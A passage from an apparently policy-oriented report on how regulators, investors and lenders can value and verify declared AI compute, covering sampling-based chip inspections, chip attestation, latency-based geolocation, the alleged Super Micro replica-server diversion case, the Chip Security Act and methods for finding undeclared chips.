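The cost to a customer depends partly on what newer chips cost to run and how much profit the AI company takes, so a 13-fold fall in cost does not mean that the same chip can do 13 times as much. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A reader of their article raised another possibility, that investors are subsidising the prices.

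Cheaper access to old chips is unlikely to explain the fall, at least for 2026, because H100 rents went up. The remaining explanations are better methods, newer hardware and lower profit margins, which the overall figure does not separate. The size of the fall is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that ranged from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test and the level of performance.

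If better methods account for only a 3-fold improvement each year, the same 100,000 chips could answer three times as many questions to a given standard after one year and nine times as many after two. Their owner could still declare the original 10^20 FLOP/s, and an inspector would confirm it.

A regulator would have to revise the limit, because the declared figure is still right and checking it more often wouldn't help. The direction of the change depends on what the limit is for. If the danger comes from reaching a particular ability, such as helping someone design a weapon, better methods are a reason to lower the limit over time. If the aim is to identify the few most advanced developers, the limit has to rise, or growth in training runs will bring many ordinary companies above it. The 13-fold figure would be a poor guide to how far to move a training limit in either direction, because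 it measures the cost of running finished models, not the compute needed to train them.

### Dollars, chips or FLOP/s

An investor should want the figure in dollars, because a working chip can still lose its owner money. Book value is useful only if the investor knows the useful life assumed in calculating it. The investor also needs recent market prices and the chips' contracted income. A figure in FLOP/s would help compare hardware but would not show whether anyone is paying to use it.

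Dollar value would be a bad basis for a regulator's limit. A company could halve its reported holding by switching to a shorter useful life for its chips, and a rise in rents could push another company over the limit even if it added no chips.

A plain chip count avoids those problems but treats old and new chips as equal. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes with Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing capacity of the chips shipped doubled, to that of 2 million H100s. The average chip shipped went from the equivalent of about two H100s to two and a half in three months. Under a limit on chip numbers, a developer could keep expanding its capacity by replacing old chips with new ones.

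FLOP/s is therefore the better unit for a regulator concerned with training, provided the declaration also lists the number of chips of each model. With that list, an inspector can check the total against the physical chips, and the regulator can recalculate it if FLOP/s turns out to be the wrong measure, which is a real possibility for inference. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that also takes account of memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so FLOP/s alone would have missed much of the growth.

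### What lenders check

Lenders accept chips as collateral, so they already have to keep track of them over several years. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against chips in August 2023, and companies have since announced more than $20 billion of such loans, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing. In December 2026 CoreWeave set terms for a further $4.3 billion loan over six years, to buy Nvidia equipment for a contract with Meta (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026)).

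Lenders first need to establish who owns the chips and who else has a claim on them. Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* describes the usual American arrangement. A separate company owns the chips, which helps keep them out of reach of the operator's other creditors. The lender then files a UCC-1, a public notice of its claim, and a second lender can search for such notices before accepting the same chips as collateral. The notice records a claim but does not prove that the chips exist or that its description matches the hardware in the building.

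A borrower could exploit that weakness by pledging the same chips to two lenders. Figure's *How blockchain lending infrastructure eliminates double-pledging fraud* (2026) warns that conventional audits fail to catch double pledging in lending generally. Figure sponsored the paper and sells an alternative to these audits, so it has reason to stress the risk. No double pledge of AI chips appears to have come to light, but that is only mildly reassuring because most of these loans are young, and two lenders may not discover that they have claims on the same chips until the borrower stops paying both.

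Location matters because a lender has to be able to repossess the chips. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that lenders feared SpaceX might launch the leased chips into orbit, where nobody could recover them after a default. The deal is apparently the lease that SpaceX signed on 1 December, and it might not include a written promise to keep the chips on Earth.

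An ordinary move can make a location record wrong just as easily. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* that a rack of some of Nvidia's most powerful chips was at a data centre in China, despite American export restrictions. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the serial numbers were its own and said it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 (Shalev, *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips*, 2026). Gigabyte's delivery record was correct when it was made, but within about a year it no longer showed where the rack was.

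Lenders find it harder to know how well the chips are running. Under a $5 billion loan agreement from 2025, xAI's lenders can take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs if xAI defaults, and rent it out until they recover their money. McNulty argues that the cluster's value depends on how its operators have set it up, how it is performing and whether the people who understand it would stay, and that lenders can see none of this. A lender could confirm all 200,000 serial numbers and still find, after taking over the cluster, that its staff could not run it. McNulty's article also gives a 9% failure rate that is too high, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

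The lender looks mostly at revenue. Wing reports that CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate when a large cloud company has contracted to use the chips, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it when the customer is weaker. The hardware is broadly the same, so the difference reflects the customer's ability to pay. This makes chip-backed loans a weaker precedent for attesting compute than their size suggests. A lender with a reliable customer's contract has less need to know exactly what is in the data centre, whereas a regulator has no such income to rely on.

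### Revaluing the chips during a loan

Lenders protect themselves against falling prices mainly through the terms of the loan. In the example from lesbarclays, they lend 50 to 60% of the quick-sale value, or $10,000 to $15,000 for a chip that cost at least $35,000 new. CoreWeave's lenders also required it to repay the whole loan in instalments over the term. According to 9fin, a financial news service, the lenders worried most about what the chips would be worth later, and a final lump-sum payment would have exposed them to that risk.

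A lender can tolerate an out-of-date valuation when the debt is well below the collateral's value. Suppose a lender advances 55% of a quick-sale value of $22,500, which is $12,375, and the borrower repays it evenly over five years. After one year the borrower owes $9,900, so a sale would still cover the debt if the quick-sale value had fallen by up to 56%.

There is no standard interval for revaluing chips, though some lenders commission an appraisal once a year and follow market prices in between. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) describes a service that gives lenders valuations throughout the loan, with a contractual warranty backed by the insurer Munich Re. The warranty goes further than an accountant's attestation because it provides for payment if the valuation proves wrong. Nobody offers regulators a similar warranty for a FLOP/s figure.

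Tokens linked to chips face a stricter test than loans if holders expect to redeem them at a fixed price at any time. USD.AI, which lends against GPUs, avoids that test for its dollar token. Forkast reports that short-term US government debt backs the token one for one, while separate digital warehouse receipts represent the chips. USD.AI's individual loans are also much smaller than CoreWeave's. Enki AI's *NVIDIA GPU Financing, $130 B in AI Data Center Delays* mentions one of $34 million to Nex Gen Cloud in June 2026. In *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*, the law firm Bird & Bird considers newer forms of chip finance legally uncertain and not yet widely practicable in Europe.

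### How often to renew the figure

For a regulator, the main source of error is growth. If a developer's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world total, its true capacity will exceed its last declaration by 27% after three months and by 160% after a year. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in estimates of training compute. By that standard, the declaration would be out of date after about 14 weeks, so renewing it quarterly would be just often enough. A developer whose capacity quadrupled each year would need to renew after about 10 weeks. Such growth is plausible. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year, although spending and capacity need not rise together.

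Quarterly figures could still miss a large cluster that a developer rented for a month and then gave back. A regulator looking for training runs would also need prompt notice of big changes in the chips a developer can use. Export controls depend on knowing when chips are moved, and a missing rack could go unnoticed for months between scheduled declarations.

| Purpose | Most useful figure | Reasonable renewal |
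|---|---|---|
| Investing in a company that owns chips | Book value with the assumed useful life, market value and contracted income | Every quarter, with the accounts |
| Lending against chips | Quick-sale value, claims on the chips, location and contracted income | Valuation every quarter; prompt notice if chips move or a customer stops paying |
| Enforcing a limit on capacity | FLOP/s, with a count of each chip model | Every quarter, or sooner after a large purchase or rental |
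| Enforcing export controls | Serial numbers and locations | Whenever a chip changes hands or moves |

Lenders could value the chips less often if the loan were small compared with the chips' value. A token issuer that promised to redeem chip-backed tokens on demand would need current prices every day, because a 5% fall in a week could wipe out a surplus as small as Tether's. The regulator's limit also needs review, probably once a year, because a fivefold annual increase in training runs can make the limit outdated even if every declaration under it is still accurate.

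## Can an inspector confirm that the declared chips exist?

A regulator who receives a new declaration every quarter still has to find out whether the chips on it are real. The method for inspecting gold carries over almost step by step. An inspector takes the list to the building, looks for items selected from it, tests whether they are genuine and accounts for any differences. This works better for running chips than for gold, because the inspector can verify their identity electronically. It works worse for chips in boxes, as they were in the best-documented attempt to deceive chip inspectors, which American prosecutors described in March 2026.

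### Taking the gold count to a data centre

The count starts with a list of the chips' serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald, who propose ways to check that exported chips stay where American rules allow, would have the owner send this list before the visit, along with a map of the racks, records of the chips' arrival, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

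The inspector needs something to compare the owner's list with, because the list is only a more detailed version of the owner's claim. For gold, the vault operator can supply a list. A developer that rents its chips can ask the cloud provider for one, but a company that runs its own data centre has no outside party to ask. The next best source is the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has figures from licence applications and export filings for chips sent abroad. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these figures add up past shipments and do not show what a building contains today. BIS requires inventory logs and a report every six months from foreign data centres with standing approval to receive controlled chips, but its general rules do not require owners to keep logs.

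The inspector then picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those machines. Staff should not learn which ones until the inspector is in the building. This procedure tests whether declared chips exist. Testing for undeclared chips, by checking machines on the floor against the list or looking for other buildings, is harder.

At each machine, the inspector compares the serial number with the list and looks for signs that someone has moved the label. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to check that the equipment works. This may be the most important step for chips, though gold inspections have no equivalent because a gold bar has no function to test.

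Finally, the inspector reconciles the count with the owner's purchases. Suppose suppliers delivered 104,000 chips, and the owner declares 100,000 and says it sold 3,100 and scrapped 900. The inspector can ask the buyers to confirm the sales, but should check the scrapped chips just as carefully, because an owner could hide secret sales by reporting the chips as broken. At the failure rate recorded for H100s on the Delta supercomputer, 100,000 chips would produce about 820 failures a year, so a claim of 900 is believable, while a claim of 5,000 would not be.

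### How many chips to check

No inspector will open every server in a large data centre. If a share *d* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If a fraction *d* of the declared chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance that every chip checked is present is (1 − *d*)^*n*, the same formula as for random dates in a reserve check. If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

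The size of the fleet hardly affects the number of checks needed. The same 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000. For a fleet of 1,000, about 260 are enough, because an inspector who never checks the same chip twice will have covered about a quarter of the list.

If a developer declares 100,000 chips and an inspector finds every chip in a sample of 299, that is good evidence that fewer than 1,000 are missing, but poor evidence that none are. If 200 were missing, the sample would include at least one of them only 45% of the time. A regulator enforcing a limit on compute can ignore a gap that small, but an export control agency can't, because the missing chips may be in a country that was not allowed to have them.

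The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If someone has put a replica in its place, the inspector may accept it. Let *c* be the chance that a check exposes a replica. The formula becomes:

1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*

If each check exposes a replica only one time in ten, the inspector needs about 2,995 checks to have the same 95% chance.

| Share of chips replaced by replicas | Every check exposes a replica | Half do | One in ten does |
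|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

*Checks needed for a 95% chance of exposing at least one replica*

An inspector who doubles the quality of each check can therefore halve the sample. Better checks also address a flaw in the formula, which treats each check as an independent chance to detect a replica, even though replicas from one workshop will probably all look alike. An inspector who reads only labels, and accepts the first replica because its label is right, will accept the other 2,994 for the same reason.

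An H100 server usually holds eight chips, and anyone removing chips is likely to take the whole server. If 1% of the servers were missing, an inspector who checked all eight chips in each of 38 servers would have only a 32% chance of noticing. Although the inspector would have looked at 304 chips, this amounts to only 38 independent checks, because chips in the same server are likely to be present or missing together. Checking one chip in each of 299 servers would be better.

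### The replicas in the warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment, which doesn't name the manufacturer, but the server maker Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people connected with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

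According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say it was a front for buyers in China, and allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As the front company's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and ordered audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The defendants allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem the front company had enough data centre space. They also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers where the front company was supposed to be storing the real ones. The Department of Justice published photographs of replicas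 that it says were in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025.

Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected the customer's purchases. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker moved serial-number labels onto the replicas beforehand and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes, and that Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They therefore want inspectors to receive, in advance, the names and credentials of everyone who will be present.

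A larger sample would have helped little. If nearly everything in a room is a replica, almost any item the inspector picks will be one, and trying to switch it on would expose it. The alleged scheme relied on inspectors looking only at boxes and labels.

The servers' supposed location should also have raised questions. At $40,000 for each GPU and its share of a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 GPUs, which would draw more than 40 megawatts in use. A customer that had installed them would have had an enormous electricity bill, which an inspector could have asked the power company to confirm. If the customer had left a large part of them in storage, the inspector could have asked why it had bought such expensive chips and not used them. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that even an inspector without a reliable list can notice that a building is too small for the chips it is supposed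 to hold.

Super Micro's 2024 review shows how weak a small sample can be. An investigation led by a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of export-control evasion, as Gerut reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Court records suggest that the alleged smuggling scheme was already under way. If 5% of the company's export transactions had been diversions and investigators had picked 11 at random, they would have had a 43% chance of picking at least one, and they would still have had to see through any false documents.

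An ordinary financial audit might not have helped either. An investigation that the company's independent directors finished in August 2026 found no evidence that its published accounts were unreliable. The accounts could be reliable even if every allegation in the indictment is true, because the customer did buy the servers. An auditor could have correctly confirmed the sales and payments without learning where the servers were.

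On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027. The charges against Liaw and Chang have not been proven. Super Micro is not a defendant, and the directors' investigation found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

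### A signature from the chip

An inspector can use chip attestation to tell a real chip from a replica with the right label. It works much like the signature that the owner of a bitcoin address uses to prove control of it. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old reply.

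Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then using chip attestation to confirm them, because attestation takes more time and resources than reading a label. That makes sense if inspectors have to set up the test at each server. In a data centre where the chips are already running on a network, software could send the request to every chip, and the inspector would not need to take a sample. If 99,400 of 100,000 declared chips returned valid signatures, the inspector could spend the visit on the 600 that did not. Some would be under repair or switched off, and the owner would have to show where they were.

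It would also expose double counting that a dishonest vault could get away with. If two data centres counted the same chip and their results went to one regulator, the same key would appear twice. Inspectors who worked separately would miss the duplicate.

Chip attestation does not establish who controls a chip. A rented chip produces the same valid signature as one the developer owns, just as someone else's bitcoin can pass a proof of reserves. Attestation also does not work on a chip without power. In a warehouse like the one in the indictment, the inspector would have to choose some boxes, unpack the servers and power them on. Testing many servers this way would be laborious, but if most of the boxes contained replicas, testing one or two would probably reveal the deception.

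The signature also doesn't show where the chip is, because a reply can travel over a network from another building or country. An inspector in the room can deal with this by connecting directly to the machine, but a remote inspector needs a separate test of location.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can show that a chip is nearby. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a request and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the landmark. It is probably closer, because the chip and the network equipment use up part of that time.

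That is accurate enough for some export rules. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that replied to a landmark in Singapore within four milliseconds could not be in China. A data centre close to a border would need a much closer landmark. The method can't identify a particular building, so an inspector could confirm that the declared chips are in the right region but not that they are in the developer's hall.

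A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could also add delay on purpose to hide a chip's location. It would therefore be sensible to treat a slow reply as no confirmation. They also warn that unusually fast connections could make a distant chip seem closer, which matters if the system estimates distances from typical internet speeds. Using the speed of light as the limit would remove that error but require more landmarks.

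An adversary could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific location, so that a false reading has to agree with several others. The chip's key must stay secret too, because anyone who copied it could sign from somewhere else.

The method costs little for what it offers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper annual figure is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025. A basic version of the method has already worked on H100s.

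However, signal delay only works once the chips are installed and online, so it would not have located the servers that were supposedly in the front company's warehouses. It could still have helped if customers had faced a deadline for bringing their chips online. A customer whose billion dollars' worth of chips had sent no replies six months after delivery would have been an obvious candidate for a visit.

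### Cameras and return requests

Video costs less than sending inspectors. An owner can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera around the data centre while the inspector directs them. International nuclear inspectors already use fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands.

The main worry is that the video may be fake, since AI can now generate convincing video during a live call. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular server. For fixed cameras, they suggest using ones that sign their own footage, each placed in view of another. Laser scanners could separately record whether anything has moved.

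Even when video is genuine, a good replica can fool an inspector, just as it can during a walk through the warehouse. Cameras are more useful for showing what happens between inspections. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the replicas being prepared, and the Department of Justice published the stills, but the footage helped only because investigators later obtained it.

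A return request goes further than any of these. BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random from a central registry and require its owner to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine the chip, compare its identifiers with the records and send it back. This would give the regulator something like a token holder's right to redeem, which nobody otherwise has over a developer's chips.

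The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from another country, though air freight can cross a border in less than two days. To reduce that risk, BIS could require the owner to use an established courier such as FedEx, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from. The staff who receive the chips would also need training, secure storage and a way to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's label. Chip attestation on arrival would help them detect both. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

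Avellar and Grunewald think that return requests would add only a small fraction to the roughly 0.45% of chips that Delta's operators already replaced each year, counting A100s and H100s together. The disruption depends on how much the regulator wants to learn about each owner. At Delta's rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. To find out with 95% confidence whether 1% of that fleet was missing, the regulator would have to make 299 requests. This would increase removals by two-thirds and, at $30,000 a chip, mean shipping about $9 million of hardware over the year. If BIS spread the same 299 requests over every exported chip in the world, the burden would be tiny, but it would learn almost nothing about any one company. In some newer systems, several processors share one board, so the owner might have to send all of them to return one.

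Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how hard it would be to evade:

| Method | Effectiveness | In use for such checks? | Access to the owner's premises or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Similar checks are | None beyond existing records |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Extensive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Similar checks are | Limited, mainly for installation |
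| Video tour directed by the inspector | Medium | Similar checks are | Limited |
| Random return request | High | No | Limited |
| Location from signal delay | High | No | None beyond the chip's reply |

A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method difficult to evade. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, and nobody has tested them by trying to beat the methods. The high rating for on-site inspections seems generous unless the inspector switches machines on, given what prosecutors say happened in December 2025. The high rating for signal delay also seems generous, because the same paper describes ways around it, several of which a state could probably afford. Return requests most deserve a high rating, because the regulator receives the chip itself.

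Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods, with signal delay as the routine check, video as a follow-up and visits for the most suspicious cases. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the work because BIS is short of money and staff. No accreditation system exists yet. If one is created, the allegation about a "friendly" auditor is a good reason not to let the chips' owner choose the auditor.

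### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has been developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to introduce the feature on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

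The requirement is a step towards routine checks, but it would do little to confirm a declaration by a developer whose chips are in American data centres or belong to one of the largest cloud companies. It also makes Nvidia the source of the evidence. An American regulator may be comfortable with that, but under a treaty China would have less reason to accept measurements from an American company's servers. Google's and Huawei's chips would also need their own systems.

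Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have reached unauthorised locations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of early December.

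In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a different view from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible, and he describes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Still, Nvidia has decided to require tracking software from some customers, which makes the association's doubts about feasibility hard to sustain.

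A more serious problem is that the Act might demand little. Newsroom America describes three ways to comply: facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. A company's statement is what a regulator needs to verify, so that option would add almost nothing by itself. The Commerce Department would decide which methods to require.

The wording on inspections is also weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House committee passed, which refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal experience, argues that visits must be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. Tether's 2017 reserve check and the allegations about the Super Micro servers support that argument. The text would let the Commerce Department choose random dates but not require it to.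 The department would also have up to a year after the Act became law to impose any requirement.

### Chips compared with cash and gold

Running chips are the easiest of the three to confirm, because a chip can identify itself in moments and an inspector can query all 100,000 at once. In this respect, chips are more like bitcoin than either of the traditional reserves.

Chips in storage are harder to confirm than gold. Weighing a gold bar helps verify it, but weighing a boxed server would not show whether it works. The inspector has to unpack the server and power it on, or rely on labels and paperwork.

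An accountant can choose past dates on which to check cash holdings, an advantage that gold and chips lack. To do the same for chips, a regulator would have to collect signatures from them continuously, which takes little effort for running chips but is impossible for chips still in their boxes.

The evidence for chips also depends heavily on the manufacturer, which creates the keys and keeps the records that make a signature meaningful. Inspectors rely on a gold refiner's stamp in a similar way, but if they distrust the refiner, they can have the bar assayed. If they distrust the chip manufacturer's records, they can still run a demanding calculation on the machine, but this would show only that a powerful chip is present, not which one it is.

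## Can anyone confirm that no compute was left out of the declaration?

Suppose a developer with 60,000 chips tells investors that it has 100,000. An inspector who picks serial numbers at random from the developer's list will find a missing chip almost immediately, because two in five are missing. Now suppose a treaty limits each developer to 100,000 chips, and a developer with 140,000 declares 100,000. Every serial number on its list belongs to a real chip, and all 100,000 chips return a signature if the inspector requests one. Checking the list again would not reveal the other 40,000 chips, which are in a building that the developer never mentioned.

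Accountants who check reserves mostly guard against overstated holdings, but a compute limit gives owners a reason to understate theirs. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule only caps how much compute each party owns, the verifier does not need to know what the chips are doing and, after collecting the declarations, only has to make sure that nobody has large undeclared clusters. They also assume that a violator will exploit whichever check is weakest. Perfect inspections of declared chips would therefore achieve little if it were easy to hide others.

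Some developers have reasons both to overstate their compute to investors and to understate it to regulators. A company that advertises its capacity to investors takes a risk if it gives a regulator a much lower figure, because the regulator can read the investor material too. A regulator could also check that every chip a developer has pledged to its lenders appears in the declaration. These checks wouldn't reveal a government's secret military cluster, because the government has no investors to impress and no need to borrow against the chips.

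### How auditors look for missing debts

The closest task in accounting is the search for debts that a company has left out of its books. Auditors usually start with an entry in the books, such as an asset, and check that the asset exists. To find missing debts, they work in the other direction, starting with evidence from outside the books and looking for the matching entry.

Payments made after the end of the year are a good place to start looking for debts missing from a company's accounts. If the company paid a builder in January for work done in November, it owed the builder money on 31 December, and that debt should be in the accounts. Auditors also read unpaid invoices, ask the company's lawyers about claims against it, and may write to regular suppliers, including some to whom the company says it owes nothing.

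A regulator could look for undeclared compute in the same way, by taking a chip seller's delivery record, a large electricity bill or an order for cooling equipment and checking whether it matches a declared cluster.

However, auditors looking for debts can expect some help from the people who are owed money. A customer whom an exchange leaves out of its Merkle tree can discover the omission and has good reason to complain. But nobody loses money when a developer leaves a chip off its declaration, and the chip's seller, who has already been paid, may want to keep the customer. Auditors also have a right to see the company's records, although this helped little with FTX's hidden debts, because a closely connected company owed the money. A regulator looking for chips may have to search in countries where it has no rights.

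### Balancing chips sold against chips declared

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier can start with how many they have sold. Subtracting the chips that owners have retired gives the number that should still exist, and subtracting the declared chips leaves the number that nobody has explained:

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to date | 1,000,000 |
| Less: retired | 20,000 |
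| **Should still exist** | **980,000** |
| Less: declared by all owners | 940,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **40,000** |

Nuclear inspectors do a similar sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". If each of the 40,000 chips has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and they run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they can do:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

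Owners have declared 96% of the chips that should exist, but the remaining 4% is enough for a training run above the threshold of 10^26 operations in the abandoned American reporting rule.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. Some chips could be on a ship or in a distributor's warehouse, and others could belong to owners too small to report. Unreported breakdowns would explain only a little of it. At the failure rate recorded for H100s on the Delta supercomputer, a million chips would have about 8,200 failures a year, so 40,000 failures would take nearly five years.

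Errors can also conceal a gap. If a cloud provider and its customer both declared the same 40,000 chips, the declared total would rise to 980,000 and nothing would seem to be missing. An owner could hide the gap in the same way by declaring 40,000 replicas, like the staged servers in the Super Micro case, or by reporting working chips as scrapped. The balance is therefore only as reliable as the checks that declared chips exist and that chips reported as scrapped really were.

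Matching serial numbers is much better than subtracting totals because it shows which chips were declared by two companies and which were declared by none. The undeclared chips appear only in the seller's records, which name the buyers. The verifier can then ask about 40,000 specific chips, starting with the companies that bought the most of them.

How accurate the balance must be depends on how long a violator is willing to wait:

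| Length of a 10^26 FLOP training run | Chips needed at 40% utilisation | Share of the 980,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,500 | 9.8% |
| 90 days | 32,200 | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 0.8% |

To rule out a year-long run, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the chips. Public figures are far too imprecise for this. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100s in 2024, a range of half a million chips. The verifier would need the manufacturers' records.

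A verifier would also need to know what happened to the chips after the sale. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, possibly with an exemption for small users. They acknowledge that existing chips would be a problem, because many changed hands before anyone tracked them. The inspections and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would not solve this problem, because an owner who concealed older chips at the start could leave them out of every later declaration.

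The balance is weakest when a state controls its own chipmaker, because it could understate production as well as holdings. An outsider could then estimate the upper limit on production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need and which is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That limit is useful for comparing the two countries' industries, but it is far too loose to reveal 40,000 missing chips, because 11% of Nvidia's output would be many times that number.

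### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the agency had been visiting, in buildings that the inspectors had not entered.

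The earlier inspectors had done what their agreement with Iraq required, which in practice was to confirm that declared material was still there. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. Countries that adopt it must disclose more about their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places, some at short notice. The IAEA now asks whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and Baker and colleagues based their framework for AI on this distinction.

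Tuwaitha is relevant to data centre inspections because the easiest place to hide chips may be a building that already has plenty of power and cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow another IAEA practice and compare a facility with its plans, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms. They also suggest checking for concealed power cables and unmetered generators.

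Chips are easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant in one respect, because a cluster leaves mainly warm air or water, while enrichment can leave traces of uranium in dust that inspectors can collect and analyse. But very few countries can make advanced AI chips, whereas Iraq could build much of its enrichment equipment itself.

### Estimating a data centre's size from satellite images

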